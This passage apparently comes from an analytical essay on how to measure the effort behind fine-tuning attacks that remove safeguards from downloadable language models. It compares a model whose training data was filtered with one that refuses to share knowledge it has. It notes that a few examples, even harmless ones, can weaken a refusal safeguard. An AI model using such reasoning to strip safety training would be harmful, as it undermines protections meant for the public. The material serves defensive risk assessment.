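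Measuring an attack in tokens removes the effect of batch size and lets us compare the attack with the model's original training. The 305 million tokens are about 0.06% of the 550 billion used to train the filtered model. But a token count doesn't distinguish a second pass over the same text from new text, or harmless text from the material the attacker needs. Time matters most when a defender might notice an attack and stop it, which can't happen with a downloaded model. Time also depends on the hardware. With 16 processors instead of two, the same attack might take about two hours.

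An attack's monetary cost is the closest measure of who could carry it out, provided that it includes data and expertise as well as computation. O'Brien and colleagues report that the documents and test questions for the public benchmark family they used cost more than $200,000 to produce. They estimate that good fine-tuning data could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars, hundreds of times the rental cost above. If they are right, the scarcity of data protects a filtered model much more than the computation needed for 10,000 steps does.

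The same argument offers little reassurance about a model that has the knowledge but refuses to share it. The attacker needs few examples, and even harmless ones can weaken the safeguard, so the attack requires little besides computation. The most useful figure for such a model is the least total computation a successful search requires, including failed trials. For a filtered model, it is the effort needed to obtain enough relevant data. That effort can still only be guessed because, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge, the relationship between the effort spent on a dataset and the damage it does in fine-tuning is poorly understood.
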